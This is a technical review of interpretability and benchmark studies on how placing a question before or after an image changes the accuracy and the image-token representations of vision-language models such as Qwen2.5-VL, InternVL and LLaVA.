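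In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) changed only which image tokens the text tokens can attend to. Their method runs one decoding step, identifies image tokens that receive irregular attention across layers, and stops text tokens from attending to them. Image tokens can still attend to one another, so in an image-first prompt their states do not change. Accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, rose from 55.6 to 60.5 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 68.5 to 74.5 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When randomly chosen tokens were blocked in LLaVA instead, accuracy was 55.7 percent. At least some errors therefore come from attending to the wrong image tokens and can be corrected without re-encoding the image.

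Their evidence that models already attend to the right region is weaker. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the 20 percent of image tokens with the most attention included 28.8 percent of the tokens on small objects and 21.2 percent of those on large ones, compared with about 20 percent if tokens were chosen at random. Their own measure of irregular attention raised these figures to 49.7 and 31.0 percent. The object's location could therefore partly be recovered from the pattern of attention across layers, but hardly from the amount of attention.

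A model can attend to the right object and still answer wrongly. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines 100 errors by LLaVA-1.5 on questions about whether an object is present. In about 15 percent of them, the model focused tightly on the object but still answered "No". In about 22 percent of correct answers, attention was scattered, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy.

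### Tests whose result the mask decides in advance

All these attention maps show which parts of the image later positions attend to. A map for the word "cat" can differ from a map for the word "sport" because the queries differ, even though the image tokens stay the same. Such maps are therefore not evidence that the question changes how the model encodes the image.

Some tests of the image tokens cannot detect any effect of the question. Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to predict from an image token's state whether the token is relevant to the question. In the living-room picture from the previous section, a token on the cat is irrelevant to "What sport is on TV?" but relevant to "What is the cat doing?" The token's state is the same for both questions, so the probe gives the same output and is right for exactly one of them. Any probe therefore scores 50 percent on a balanced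 test of tokens whose relevance changes in this way.

A probe could do better on an ordinary dataset by learning what people tend to ask about, since they ask about cats more often than about blank walls. It would still have no information about the specific question being asked.

Activation patching has the same problem. Copying the image states from the sport question into the cat question replaces every vector with an identical one, so the answer stays the same. The unchanged answer doesn't mean that the model ignores its image tokens or the question. Salazar and colleagues and Osaka and colleagues avoid the problem by exchanging states between different images.

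The same caution applies to attention among the image tokens. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) measures how much of this attention involves regions relevant to the question, and reports averages of 13.1 percent for 100 correct answers and 4.2 percent for 100 wrong ones. In an image-first prompt, this attention would be the same whatever the question, so the gap could not show that the question had directed it. The relevant objects might have been larger or more prominent in the images where the model answered correctly.

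A null result in either the probe or the swap can confirm that the software applies the causal mask, but it is not evidence about what the model has learned. For a test whose result the mask does not determine in advance, researchers have to measure the question tokens or the answer position, or put the question before the image.

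## How accuracy changes when the question is moved before the image

Someone who hears "How many red cars are there?" before seeing a photograph can look for red cars from the start. Similarly, a model given a question-first prompt could encode the cars in more detail than the trees. If models did this well, question-first prompts should lead to more accurate answers.

In nearly all tests of existing models, moving the question before the image lowers accuracy, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. The clearest exceptions are models that researchers trained with the text first.

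### Three models on multiple-choice questions

Gupta and Gandelsman tested three open models on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMStar (1,500 questions that require the image), RealWorldQA (765 questions about everyday scenes) and AI2D (3,088 questions about diagrams). They moved the answer options with the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the image-first score before the question-first score.

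| Model | MMStar | RealWorldQA | AI2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 61.6 / 35.5 | 61.8 / 38.2 | 83.6 / 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.1 / 45.3 | 67.8 / 60.0 | 84.5 / 69.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.9 / 44.9 | 71.6 / 65.5 | 88.0 / 78.5 |

Question-first prompts scored lower in all nine comparisons, by between 6.1 and 26.1 points.

To measure how much the scores depended on the image, Gupta and Gandelsman also ran two of the models without it. InternVL2-8B scored 29.2 percent on MMStar, where random guessing would score about 25. Adding the image raised its accuracy by 32.4 points when the image came first, but by only 6.3 points, about a fifth as much, when the question came first. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 26.6 percent without the image, and the image added 35.5 points when it came first and 18.7 when the question did.

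Gupta and Gandelsman link the smaller gaps on AI2D to models' ability to answer many diagram questions from general knowledge. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 59.3 percent of AI2D questions right without the diagram. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same model got only 40.5 percent of RealWorldQA questions right without the image, yet its gap there was about half as large (7.8 points, against 15.2 on AI2D).

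Some answers improved when the question came first. InternVL2-8B answered 487 MMStar questions correctly only when the image came first, but its net loss was about 392, which implies that it answered roughly 95 correctly only when the question came first. Some of these must be lucky guesses, since the questions are multiple-choice.

Moving the instruction before the image also made little difference to captions. When InternVL2-8B described 500 photographs in one sentence each, 6.8 percent of the captions mentioned an absent object when the image came first, and 7.2 percent did when the instruction came first, a difference of two captions. The instruction was the same for every photograph, so processing it before the image could do little harm.

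### Reasoning shrinks the gap

Qwen3-VL-8B has an "Instruct" version, which answers immediately, and a "Thinking" version, which writes out its reasoning first. Gupta and Gandelsman compared the two.

| Version and benchmark | Image-first | Question-first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, MMStar | 63.9 | 44.9 | 19.0 |
| Thinking, MMStar | 69.8 | 62.6 | 7.2 |
| Instruct, RealWorldQA | 71.6 | 65.5 | 6.1 |
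| Thinking, RealWorldQA | 73.8 | 68.8 | 5.0 |

On MMStar, the Thinking version scored 17.7 points higher than the Instruct version with the question first, but only 5.9 points higher with the image first. This may be because the Thinking version can restate the question in its reasoning, after the image. On RealWorldQA, the gap between the two versions barely changed with the order.

The size of the remaining gap on MMStar is uncertain. In a control run of the unmodified Thinking version there, the scores were 72.0 and 70.0, only 2 points apart. The two versions also differ in their training, so the written reasoning may not explain the whole improvement.

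### Five models and a stricter score

Abhinandan and colleagues used benchmarks that make it harder to score well by guessing. Each group in NaturalBench pairs two images with two questions, and group accuracy is the share of groups in which the model answers both questions correctly for both images. A model that guesses yes or no at random gets about 1 group in 16 right, and one that always says "Yes" gets none, because the correct answer to each question differs between the two images.

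Group accuracy makes differences look larger. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 79.2 percent of individual NaturalBench pairs correctly with the image first and 75.3 percent with the question first, a gap of 3.9 points. The gap in group accuracy was 8.1 points. Gaps in group accuracy are therefore not directly comparable with the multiple-choice gaps above.

The next table gives NaturalBench group accuracy and the image-first advantage, in percentage points, on three benchmarks. POPE uses ordinary accuracy. Winoground uses group accuracy and pairs two images with two captions that contain the same words in a different order.

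| Model | NaturalBench, image-first | NaturalBench, question-first | NaturalBench gap | POPE gap | Winoground gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.1 | 27.0 | 8.1 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.7 | 10.2 | 17.5 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 35.5 | 27.6 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 21.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.3 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 37.1 | 4.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 22.6 | 23.2 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With the question first, LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything, so it scored exactly 50 percent on POPE, where half the correct answers are "Yes". It scored 87.1 percent with the image first, so it could clearly do the task. Later LLaVA training code moved images to the front of the user's message, so the question-first format may have been almost new to the model. The gap between the two orders looks small on Winoground only because the model scored just 4.8 percent there even with the image first.

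Gemma-3-27B had no measurable gap on any of the three benchmarks. On NaturalBench, the 95 percent confidence interval for its gap ran from −2.6 to 1.5 points, which rules out a loss like those of the other models. Gemma was both the largest model in the comparison and the only one whose image tokens can attend to one another in both directions. Abhinandan and colleagues say they cannot tell which of these differences matters, or whether both do.

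A small gap also appeared when Qwen3-VL-8B wrote free-form answers instead of choosing from a list. On 2,000 questions from the VQAv2 dataset, the model scored 83.4 with the image first and 81.1 with the question first.

### Two different curves for the image's position

Gan and colleagues moved the image through the text in steps of a tenth of the text's length, from before the first word to after the last. In Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2 and Idefics2, accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest with the image at the start, lower with it at the end and lowest in between.

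In their tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.4 percent on MMStar with the image first and 45.8 percent with the image last, both within half a point of Gupta and Gandelsman's figures. Moving the image to the end lowered the average score across eight benchmarks by 8.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter version and 8.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter version.

The results varied a lot between benchmarks, however. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the smaller model lost 1.2 points and the larger one lost 11.8. On MuirBench, which asks about several images at once, the smaller model did better with the images last (40.4 percent against 36.9), and the larger one did about equally well either way.

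The evidence that accuracy dips when the image is in the middle of the text is weaker than the evidence that it differs between the start and the end. For both models, Gan and colleagues' scores for images placed halfway through the text match their scores for images at the end to two decimal places. Scores on seven benchmarks are unlikely to match that closely by chance, so one set was probably copied by mistake. The evidence for the U shape therefore comes only from the plotted curves.

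Zhang (2026) found a different pattern in *Where the Image Sits*. Zhang tested four Qwen models, Idefics3, LLaVA-OneVision and LLaVA-NeXT on six datasets, and took each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, without generating any text. The prompt consisted of an instruction, a question, a list of options and a reminder to answer with a letter. Zhang tested four positions for the image within this prompt.

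| Position of the image | All seven models | Qwen models | Other models | Answers that differ from image-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before all text | 70.8 | 74.5 | 65.8 | none |
| Between instruction and question | 70.9 | 74.7 | 65.7 | 4.2% |
| Between question and options | 67.4 | 73.4 | 59.4 | 18.5% |
| After all text | 52.2 | 64.8 | 35.3 | 41.0% |

Average accuracy stays flat between the first two positions and then falls, although Zhang describes the curve as a monotone decline. The share of changed answers rises at every step.

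The shapes probably differ because the image interrupts the text in different places. Zhang inserted it at natural boundaries, whereas a position based on a fraction of the text can fall in the middle of a sentence or the option list. When Zhang also positioned the image by fraction, Qwen models did worse with it after 75 percent of the text than at the end in 13 of 24 model-dataset combinations. On satellite images, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 35.3 percent with the image first, 14.3 percent with it three-quarters of the way through and 30.0 percent with it last. This is close to the U shape that Gan and colleagues report.

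The pattern was less common in the other three models, appearing in 5 of 18 combinations. The two studies also used different datasets and ways of obtaining answers, so broken-up text may be only part of the explanation.

### A question before the image can be almost harmless

The third row of Zhang's table is the most relevant to the hypothesis about encoding. In that row, the question comes before the image, and the options and the reminder come after it. The Qwen models lost only 1.1 points with this order, and Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 77.0 to 77.6 percent. Most of the loss in accuracy occurred when the options and the reminder also moved before the image.

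The drop in accuracy also depended on how much information the question contained. EuroSAT, which covers land use in satellite images, and Pets, which covers animal breeds, use the same question and options for every image. When the question was moved before the image, average accuracy across the seven models rose from 46.2 to 48.4 percent on EuroSAT and from 72.8 to 73.0 percent on Pets. In CV-Bench, a test of visual skills, each image has its own question, and accuracy fell from 79.8 to 68.0 percent.

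This suggests that models have trouble using a question that comes before the image when the text after the image doesn't make the task clear. A list of breeds after an animal picture makes the task fairly obvious, but a list of numbers doesn't show what the model should count.

### Checks on blank images, option lists and distance

Zhang replaced the photographs with plain grey images of the same size to test whether the position effect depends on the image's content. The table gives the results for A-OKVQA, a dataset of questions about images that require general knowledge. Each pair of figures shows accuracy with the image first, then with the image last.

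| Model | Accuracy, real image | Accuracy, grey image | Changed answers, real image | Changed answers, grey image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.0 / 81.0 | 47.3 / 46.7 | 13.0% | 18.7% |
| Idefics3-8B | 86.0 / 22.7 | 47.3 / 44.3 | 71.7% | 39.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 91.0 / 57.3 | 51.0 / 39.7 | 40.7% | 46.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 84.3 / 33.7 | 42.7 / 31.3 | 65.7% | 61.7% |

Moving a blank grey image changed many answers, so a changed answer is not evidence that the model encoded visual detail differently. The move hardly lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy, but it lowered the accuracy of the two LLaVA models by about 11 points each. Worse encoding of visual detail cannot explain that loss, because a blank image has no detail to encode.

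Idefics3 was less accurate with a real photograph at the end of the prompt (22.7 percent) than with a grey image there (44.3 percent). The photograph seems to have disrupted the answer, perhaps because the model's training prompts rarely placed an image after the request for a letter.

EuroSAT always has the same question and options, so when every image is grey, the 300 prompts are identical and the model gives the same answer to each. Moving the grey image therefore changed either every answer or none, depending on the model.

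In another check, Zhang removed the option list, asked separately whether each option was correct, and compared the model's tendency to say yes or no. Average accuracy on A-OKVQA and EuroSAT still fell from 66.2 to 52.4 percent when the image moved from first to last, and 42.3 percent of answers changed, so the order of the options can't be the cause. Most of the fall came from the non-Qwen models, which dropped from 65.7 to 36.6 percent, while the Qwen models dropped only from 66.7 to 64.2 percent.

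Zhang also measured the number of text tokens between the image's last token and the answer position. Depending on the model, the distance was 45 to 51 tokens with the image first, 31 to 33 with the image between the question and the options, and 4 to 6 with the image last. Accuracy was lowest with the image last, when the image was closest to the answer and the question was far from it, so these losses don't come from the image being too far away.

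The paper is inconsistent about whether it separates the effect of the image's position in the prompt from the effect of its distance from the answer. It says that the study did not vary distance independently of position, but it also reports pairs of prompts that place the image on different sides of the option list while keeping that distance constant. Within these pairs, 14 to 72 percent of answers changed. If the pairs worked as described, position matters even when the image's distance from the answer is fixed. However, the pairs don't control for the distance from the question or the options to the answer.

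### Results in favour of putting text first

In a 2026 blog post, *Why Your VLM Prompts Are Backwards*, the developer Suresh R compared putting the image first with putting the instruction first on 89 samples from OCRBench v2, a test of reading text and understanding documents. Putting the image first improved results by 13 to 18 percent in Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4B. Putting the instruction first did better only when the model had to transcribe a whole page, where it scored 0.052 higher on a 0-to-1 measure of how closely the output matches the correct text.

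That exception is weak evidence. According to the post, the full-page category had few samples, and one of them scored 0.827 with the instruction first and 0.526 with the image first. A single difference of that size could account for much of the category's average.

Gemma-3-4B has the same two-way attention within the image as the larger Gemma, which had no gap between the two orders, but it still did better with the image first (p = 0.015). Two-way attention is therefore probably not enough to remove the gap. The comparison is imperfect because the smaller model was tested on a different task, document reading, and ran in a compressed form on a laptop.

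The stronger results in favour of putting text first come from models trained for a particular task. In *SurgicalGPT* (2023), Seenivasan, Islam and colleagues extended the language model GPT-2 to answer questions about surgical images, such as what a pair of scissors is doing. They put the text first, reasoning that people understand a question before they search an image for the answer, but also trained versions with the image first. The table gives accuracy for two image encoders on two datasets.

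| Dataset and image encoder | Image-first | Question-first |
|---|---|---|
| EndoVis18, ResNet18 | 63.4 | 68.1 |
| EndoVis18, ViT | 64.9 | 66.6 |
| PSI-AVA, ResNet18 | 55.4 | 59.3 |
| PSI-AVA, ViT | 60.2 | 65.5 |

Seenivasan and colleagues suggest that the model keeps the question in context while it processes the image. Another plausible explanation is that the advantage comes from GPT-2's original training on text alone, and not from a better encoding of the image. GPT-2 can process a question that comes first exactly as it would process ordinary text, whereas a question placed after the image follows a block of vectors unlike anything in that training.

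The *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025) describes an interface-grounding model, which takes a screenshot and a description of something on it, such as a button, and outputs the point to click. The developers trained it with each input order and tested it at two limits on the number of image crops. The table gives the percentage of clicks that landed inside the correct area.

| Test set | Fewer crops, image-first | Fewer crops, text-first | More crops, image-first | More crops, text-first |
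|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-V2, mobile | 85.1 | 87.5 | 85.4 | 87.1 |
| ScreenSpot-V2, desktop | 82.7 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| ScreenSpot-V2, web | 81.1 | 83.1 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 14.6 | 18.7 | 27.7 | 30.6 |
| Gold-S, Windows software | 84.3 | 86.7 | 86.1 | 89.2 |

Putting the question before the image raised accuracy in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. Some of these gains are small in absolute terms. On Gold-S, which has 211 samples, a gain of 2.4 points is about five more correct clicks. The largest gain was on ScreenSpot-Pro, which has 1,581 samples of high-resolution professional software. Its targets cover 0.07 percent of the screen on average.

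The report attributes the gains to the causal mask, which lets the image tokens attend to the instruction only if the text comes first. This could well help with grounding, because the model has to find one small target among many similar ones. The click scores fit this explanation but don't confirm it, because they don't measure the image tokens.

Together, these results suggest that putting the question first does not in itself reduce accuracy. Models trained with this order gained a few points on tasks where the text specifies what to look for. The large losses occurred in general-purpose models, which were often trained mostly on image-first data.

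### Why accuracy cannot show whether the encoding changed

Moving the question in front of the image changes several things at once:

- The image tokens' hidden states can depend on the question.
- The question is farther from the answer position, with the whole image in between, and its tokens can no longer collect information from the image.
- The prompt may have a format that was rare in the model's training.

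An accuracy score combines all of these effects. A 14-point loss could consist of a 4-point gain from better image encoding, an 8-point loss from distance and a 10-point loss from the unfamiliar format. It could also consist of a 7-point loss from each of distance and format with no change in encoding, or part of it could come from worse encoding. Accuracy alone therefore does not show whether the encoding changed, or whether a change helped.

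Abhinandan and colleagues resized 916 NaturalBench images to vary the number of image tokens Qwen3-VL-8B received. The accuracy gap between the two orders grew from 5 points with 64 image tokens to 8 points with 324, then levelled off. The growth fits the idea that distance matters, since a larger image puts more tokens between the question and the answer when the question comes first. They attribute the levelling off to image-first accuracy reaching its ceiling while question-first accuracy kept rising with the extra detail.

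Another of their tests fits this idea less well. They left the question at the start and put two or three copies of the image after it, which made the distance roughly two or three times as long. Group accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0 percent to 28.1 percent with two copies and 28.0 percent with three. The extra copies may have helped because tokens in a later copy can attend to the whole of an earlier one, and this could have hidden any harm from the added distance.

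Moving a general system message from after the image to before it changes the image tokens' states but leaves the question next to the answer. When Abhinandan and colleagues did this, group accuracy rose from 33.9 to 35.0 percent on NaturalBench and from 28.0 to 31.8 percent on Winoground, so changing the image states with earlier text doesn't always lower accuracy. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the changed image states, because putting the system message first also matches the format used in training.

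Task-specific training, as in the grounding model, reduces the mismatch with training but leaves the other differences in place. If distance still lowers accuracy in that model, processing the text first must add more than the net gain of 0.5 to 4.1 points. If training removed this effect, the benefit of processing the text first could be as small as the net gain.

A gap of zero is just as ambiguous. Gemma-3-27B might encode the image the same way whether or not a question comes first, or it might encode the image better after a question but lose an equal amount of accuracy elsewhere. Telling these apart requires measuring the image tokens directly.

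## How image tokens change when the question precedes them

When a question such as "What object is left of the blue square?" comes before a picture, every image token can attend to the question, but the model could still encode the picture as it would for any other question. We can't tell from accuracy whether the encoding depends on the question, because moving the question also changes other things.

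Measurements of image tokens show that at least some models do use the preceding question when processing the image. In tests with simple coloured shapes, an object's tokens encode whether the question is about that object, and in later layers they represent its colour and shape more strongly. There is less evidence that the model's answer depends on these changes.

### How far the hidden states move

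*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the request in a prompt while keeping the prompt's length fixed. With the image first, the largest change in the image-token states was 0.0, as the causal mask requires. With the request first, it reached 155.7. This shows that the states depend on the request when it comes first, but not how much useful information they gain from it, because a few unusually large values can produce a high maximum.

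Abhinandan and colleagues compared each image token at layer 18 of Qwen3-VL-8B when the question came before the image with the same token when the model received the image alone. The cosine similarity averaged 0.86 and fell to 0.62 in the most affected patches.

Most of this average shift seems to come from the system message rather than the question. The system message says only that a helpful assistant is chatting with a curious user, yet it alone lowered the mean cosine to 0.91. A cosine of 0.91 is an angle of about 24 degrees, and a cosine of 0.86 is about 31 degrees.

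Comparing two questions removes this problem because both prompts have the same system message. Abhinandan and colleagues put the television question before the living-room picture in one prompt and the cat question before it in the other. The cosine similarity between the two sets of image states fell with depth, reaching 0.825 at the last layer.

They also subtracted the image-alone states from each set, which gave one shift per question. The two shifts were 92 to 96 percent the same. They interpret the common part as a signal that some question is present. But their baseline had no system message, so the common part also includes the system message's effect. A baseline with the system message and a neutral sentence of the same length would separate the question's effect from the system message's.

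The shifts were also not concentrated on the object the question asked about. The cat question changed the television's patches about as much as the television question did, and the maps of the two shifts had a correlation of 0.98. This result comes from a single picture, and Abhinandan and colleagues suggest that DeepStack, which adds encoder features at several decoder layers, could have spread a local change over the whole image.

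A shift can also be large without being helpful. Zhang and colleagues showed this with linear probes that use the state at the answer position to predict whether a request about a picture is unsafe. Their prompts put the image first. When they replaced or swapped the requests, 6.3 to 32.2 percent of the probes' predictions on public benchmarks changed.

Zhang and colleagues also trained new probes on prompts without the real requests and tested them on unseen images. In 12 of 16 comparisons, these probes ranked hazards at least as well as probes trained with the requests. In the other four, the request improved the ranking score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The earlier result therefore doesn't show that the probes needed the request. The labels in these benchmarks mostly followed the image, so the request changed the states without adding much that the probes could use. A question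 could likewise change the image tokens that follow it without giving a probe much new information.

### Words that appear in the patches

The logit lens shows what changes in a more readable form, but image tokens produce sensible words even without a question. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the causal mask hid the question from the image tokens, yet tokens on a plate still gave "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onwards. Finding the word "plate" after a question about plates would therefore not show that the question had changed the tokens. To show that, the same patches would have to give different words under another prompt.

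Abhinandan and colleagues compared the two orders using the photograph and the question "Is an adult chasing a child?" At layer 32, some patches gave "boy" and "running" when the image came first. When the question came first, the same patches gave "ahead" and "chase", and the words "adult" and "child" also appeared. Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the question steers the model's perception towards relevant concepts.

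Another possibility is that the image tokens pick up words from the question. The question contains "adult", "child" and something close to "chase", and an image token that attends to these words could carry them even if the picture doesn't show a chase. "Ahead" fits this explanation less well, but it is one word in one photograph. A question about something absent from the image would help distinguish the two explanations. If patches on a running boy gave "dog" after "Is a dog chasing a child?", the model would be copying from the prompt.

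In the living-room picture, the logit-lens probabilities were concentrated in the right places, even though the raw shifts were spread over the whole image. At layer 28, the probability of cat words was 8.6 times as concentrated inside the cat's outline box as outside it, and the ratio for sport and television words was 5.4.

Abhinandan and colleagues report only how much these probabilities change between the two questions, because the direction of the change was not stable. The test therefore doesn't show that asking about the cat makes the cat's patches represent a cat more strongly.

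### Relevant text can improve the stored image values

Liu, Kamath and colleagues used tasks with known correct answers to test whether preceding text makes the image values more useful. They placed text before the image in LLaVA-OneVision 7B and repeated two of their earlier tests: finding the region that a phrase describes (RefCOCO) and matching points between two pictures (SPair-71K). They also added a third test, which used the values to identify the parts of driving scenes from BDD-10K.

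The relevant text was an image caption for RefCOCO, the object's class name for SPair-71K, and a sentence giving the time of day and road type for BDD-10K. One control used an unrelated sentence about a table with croissants, tea and figs. The other used the wrong class name or the wrong time of day and road type.

| Test | No text | Relevant text | Unrelated text | Wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
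| Region for a phrase (RefCOCO) | 64.8 | 65.3 | 64.4 | not tested |
| Matching points (SPair-71K) | 46.1 | 46.5 | 45.8 | 44.9 |
| City streets by day (BDD-10K) | 69.7 | 70.4 | 68.9 | 68.5 |
| Highways by night (BDD-10K) | 63.4 | 68.2 | 63.2 | 62.1 |

Relevant text raised the scores by 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 4.8 points. The first three gains are small and could partly reflect which head happened to do best, because the scores without text are the best from any head and layer. But in every row, relevant text did better than no text, unrelated text did slightly worse than no text, and wrong text, where tested, did worst.

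The controls show that the gains come from the text's content. Comparing relevant text with no text could not have shown this, because any text before the image changes the image's tokens. However, the unrelated sentence isn't quite neutral, because it describes a different scene and may act as a mildly wrong caption. A sentence with no visual content would better measure the general effect of text.

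The gain on night scenes is large enough to matter, because the sentence supplies information that is hard to see in a dark picture. For the same reason, these results provide little evidence about whether image tokens respond to a goal. A caption or a class name gives the model a fact about the picture, whereas a question such as "What object is left of the blue square?" specifies what to look for. To test for a response to goals, researchers need prompts that set different tasks and reveal as little as possible about the picture.

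### A signal for the object in question

One group of researchers designed such prompts for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Their synthetic pictures contain three objects, each with one of six colours and one of six shapes. Each object fits the model's patch grid exactly and covers a block of 4 × 4 image tokens, so it is clear which tokens belong to which object.

The prompts covered three tasks: counting (for example, "How many red shapes are there in the image?"), yes/no questions (for example, "Is there a red shape in the image?"), and spatial questions (for example, "What object is left of the blue square?"). The researchers trained linear probes on the objects' image tokens to predict whether the prompt asked about a given object.

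The probes performed at chance in the early layers, then improved, peaking in the middle to late layers. Probes can't beat chance on this balanced test when the image comes first, so above-chance accuracy here means that information from the question had reached the image tokens.

The researchers also ran the probes with no text before the image, and with text that only described objects, such as a list of the colours and shapes in the picture. The probes stayed at chance in both cases and beat it only when the text singled out an object. The test without text rules out a visual bias learned from the dataset, such as a preference for objects in the middle. The test with descriptive text rules out a general effect of having text before the image, and also an effect of naming an object, since the description names all of them.

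The probes' success also suggests that the model compares the question with each object, and doesn't merely store the two side by side. Suppose that an object is red or blue, and the question asks about red or blue. If an image token held the object's colour and the question's colour separately, a linear probe would add one score for each:

| Object | Question | Probe's score | Is this the object in question? |
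|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | $a + c$ | Yes |
| Blue | Blue | $b + d$ | Yes |
| Red | Blue | $a + d$ | No |
| Blue | Red | $b + c$ | No |

The two "Yes" scores add up to $a + b + c + d$, and so do the two "No" scores, so the probe can't score both "Yes" cases higher than both "No" cases, whatever values it learns. A single probe can work for all four cases only if it reads a state in which the model has already matched the question to the object.

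Not every task requires the model to combine the image with the request. Zhang and colleagues built a test that paired safe and hazardous scenes with requests to describe something or to act on it, where only acting in a hazardous scene was unsafe. Probes at the answer position of Qwen3-VL-8B ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8 percent of groups, but probes given separately computed states for the image and the request reached 93.0 percent. Adding a score for the scene to a score for the request is enough to identify the unsafe case, because it has both the more dangerous scene and the more dangerous request. High probe accuracy on such a task therefore doesn't show that the model combined the two.

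### Changing the answer by moving the signal

A probe can find a signal that the model never uses. To test whether this one affects the answer, the same researchers turned it into a steering vector, a direction that they could add to an object's hidden states. The method has four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in what they ask about. For a picture with a red object and no green one, a pair could ask for the number of red shapes and the number of green shapes. Other pairs contrast "red" with "not red", or "left of the blue square" with "right of the blue square".
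2. Run the model on both prompts with the same picture, and subtract the object's states under the second prompt from its states under the first.
3. Average the differences over many examples. Whatever is particular to red or to circles tends to cancel out, which leaves a direction for "this is the object in question".
4. Multiply the vector by a chosen coefficient and add it to, or subtract it from, the states of an object's image tokens across a range of layers while the model processes a new prompt.

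If the model uses this signal, removing it from the only red object should change the answer to "How many red shapes are there?" from 1 to 0, and the answer to "Is there a red shape?" from "Yes" to "No". In the spatial task, moving the signal should make the model name a different object.

These interventions changed answers in all three tasks, though they succeeded less often in counting. The researchers infer that counting doesn't rely entirely on the signal. InternVL3-8B normally answered about 100 percent of the counting questions, 92 percent of the yes/no questions and 98 percent of the spatial questions correctly, so the interventions mostly changed correct answers.

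The researchers used random vectors as a control. This control matters most for changes such as 1 to 0 or "Yes" to "No", because damaging the model's representation of a red shape may also change the answer in this way. Random vectors sometimes produced these changes, but only with larger coefficients than the steering vectors needed. The researchers therefore used only coefficients below the point where random vectors began to work.

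The vectors also transferred between tasks. In tests of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on natural photographs, a vector worked best on the task it came from, but vectors from other tasks still worked far better than random ones. A vector from counting prompts could therefore affect which object the model treated as relevant to a spatial question. This suggests that the model uses at least partly the same signal for different kinds of question.

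The vectors succeeded on photographs, which is a demanding test because they all came from pictures of simple shapes. In the spatial task, the model had to name the new object instead of the original. Damage to the image tokens could easily stop it from naming the original object but would rarely make it name the new one.

The method did not work equally well in both models. In InternVL3, vectors for counting and yes/no questions performed poorly when built from both kinds of prompt pair, so the researchers left out the "not red" pairs. This doesn't undermine the successful interventions, but the result depends on how the vector is made.

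The experiment shows that the signal can control the answer. It is less clear how much the model relies on the signal in an ordinary run, because the researchers chose the coefficients and layers that worked best on a separate set of examples. A strong intervention in the right direction may change an answer that the signal would barely affect at its natural strength.

### Stronger colours and shapes in later layers

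The question also changes how strongly an object's tokens represent its own features. To measure this, the researchers built a concept vector for each colour and shape. For a concept $a$, such as red, they took the mean state $\mu_a$ of all red objects, subtracted the mean $\mu$ of all objects, and scaled the result to length 1:

$$V_a = \frac{\mu_a - \mu}{\lVert \mu_a - \mu \rVert}$$

They then measured how far each of the object's 16 tokens extends in this direction and took the average:

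$$\text{Proj}(o, a, p) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{t=1}^{16} h_t(o, p) \cdot V_{a,t}$$

Here $h_t(o, p)$ is the state of token $t$ of object $o$ under prompt $p$, and $V_{a,t}$ is the part of the concept vector for that token. The two prompts being compared use the same picture.

In an example with one token and two dimensions, the mean state might be (4, 5) for red objects and (1, 1) for all objects. Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives the concept vector (0.6, 0.8). If a red object's state is (5, 5) when the question is about that object, its projection onto this vector is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. If its state is (5, 2.5) when the question is about another object, the projection is 5. Asking about the object therefore amplifies red by 7 − 5 = 2.

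Three sets of prompts produced this kind of amplification:

- "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" strengthened each object's true shape and barely affected its colour, while the same prompt about colour did the reverse.
- In pictures of two overlapping objects, a request to describe the shape in front strengthened the front object's colour and shape, and a request for the shape behind strengthened those of the back object.
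- "What object is left of the blue square?" strengthened the colour and shape of the object on the left, compared with the same question about the right.

The last result is the most informative because the prompt doesn't mention the colour or shape of the object on the left. The tokens can't have copied "red" or "circle" from the text, so the model has to find the object before it can strengthen the object's features. The two prompts also differ in only one word, so any effects of the question's presence, its length or the system message are the same in both.

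The researchers propose that the middle layers identify the relevant object and later layers then sharpen its representation. The timing in the spatial task fits this proposal, because the signal for that object becomes detectable several layers before the amplification begins.

They also propose that the model suppresses competing features, because a prompt about shape lowered the projections onto shapes that were not in the picture. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because those projections could fall even if the model only strengthened the true shape. If the six shapes occur equally often, the six differences $\mu_a - \mu$ add up to zero. If these differences also have similar lengths, any state's projections onto the six concept vectors add up to about zero. An increase of 1 for the true shape then forces an average decrease of about 0.2 for the other five.

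The researchers found a similar effect without concept vectors. They made 36 pictures, one for each combination of colour and shape, and asked for the object's shape or colour. They checked whether pictures with the same shape or the same colour had similar image-token states.

Shape explained the similarities better than colour did under both prompts. Asking about colour changed how the model organized the pictures and narrowed this difference, because the match with colour improved and the match with shape got worse.

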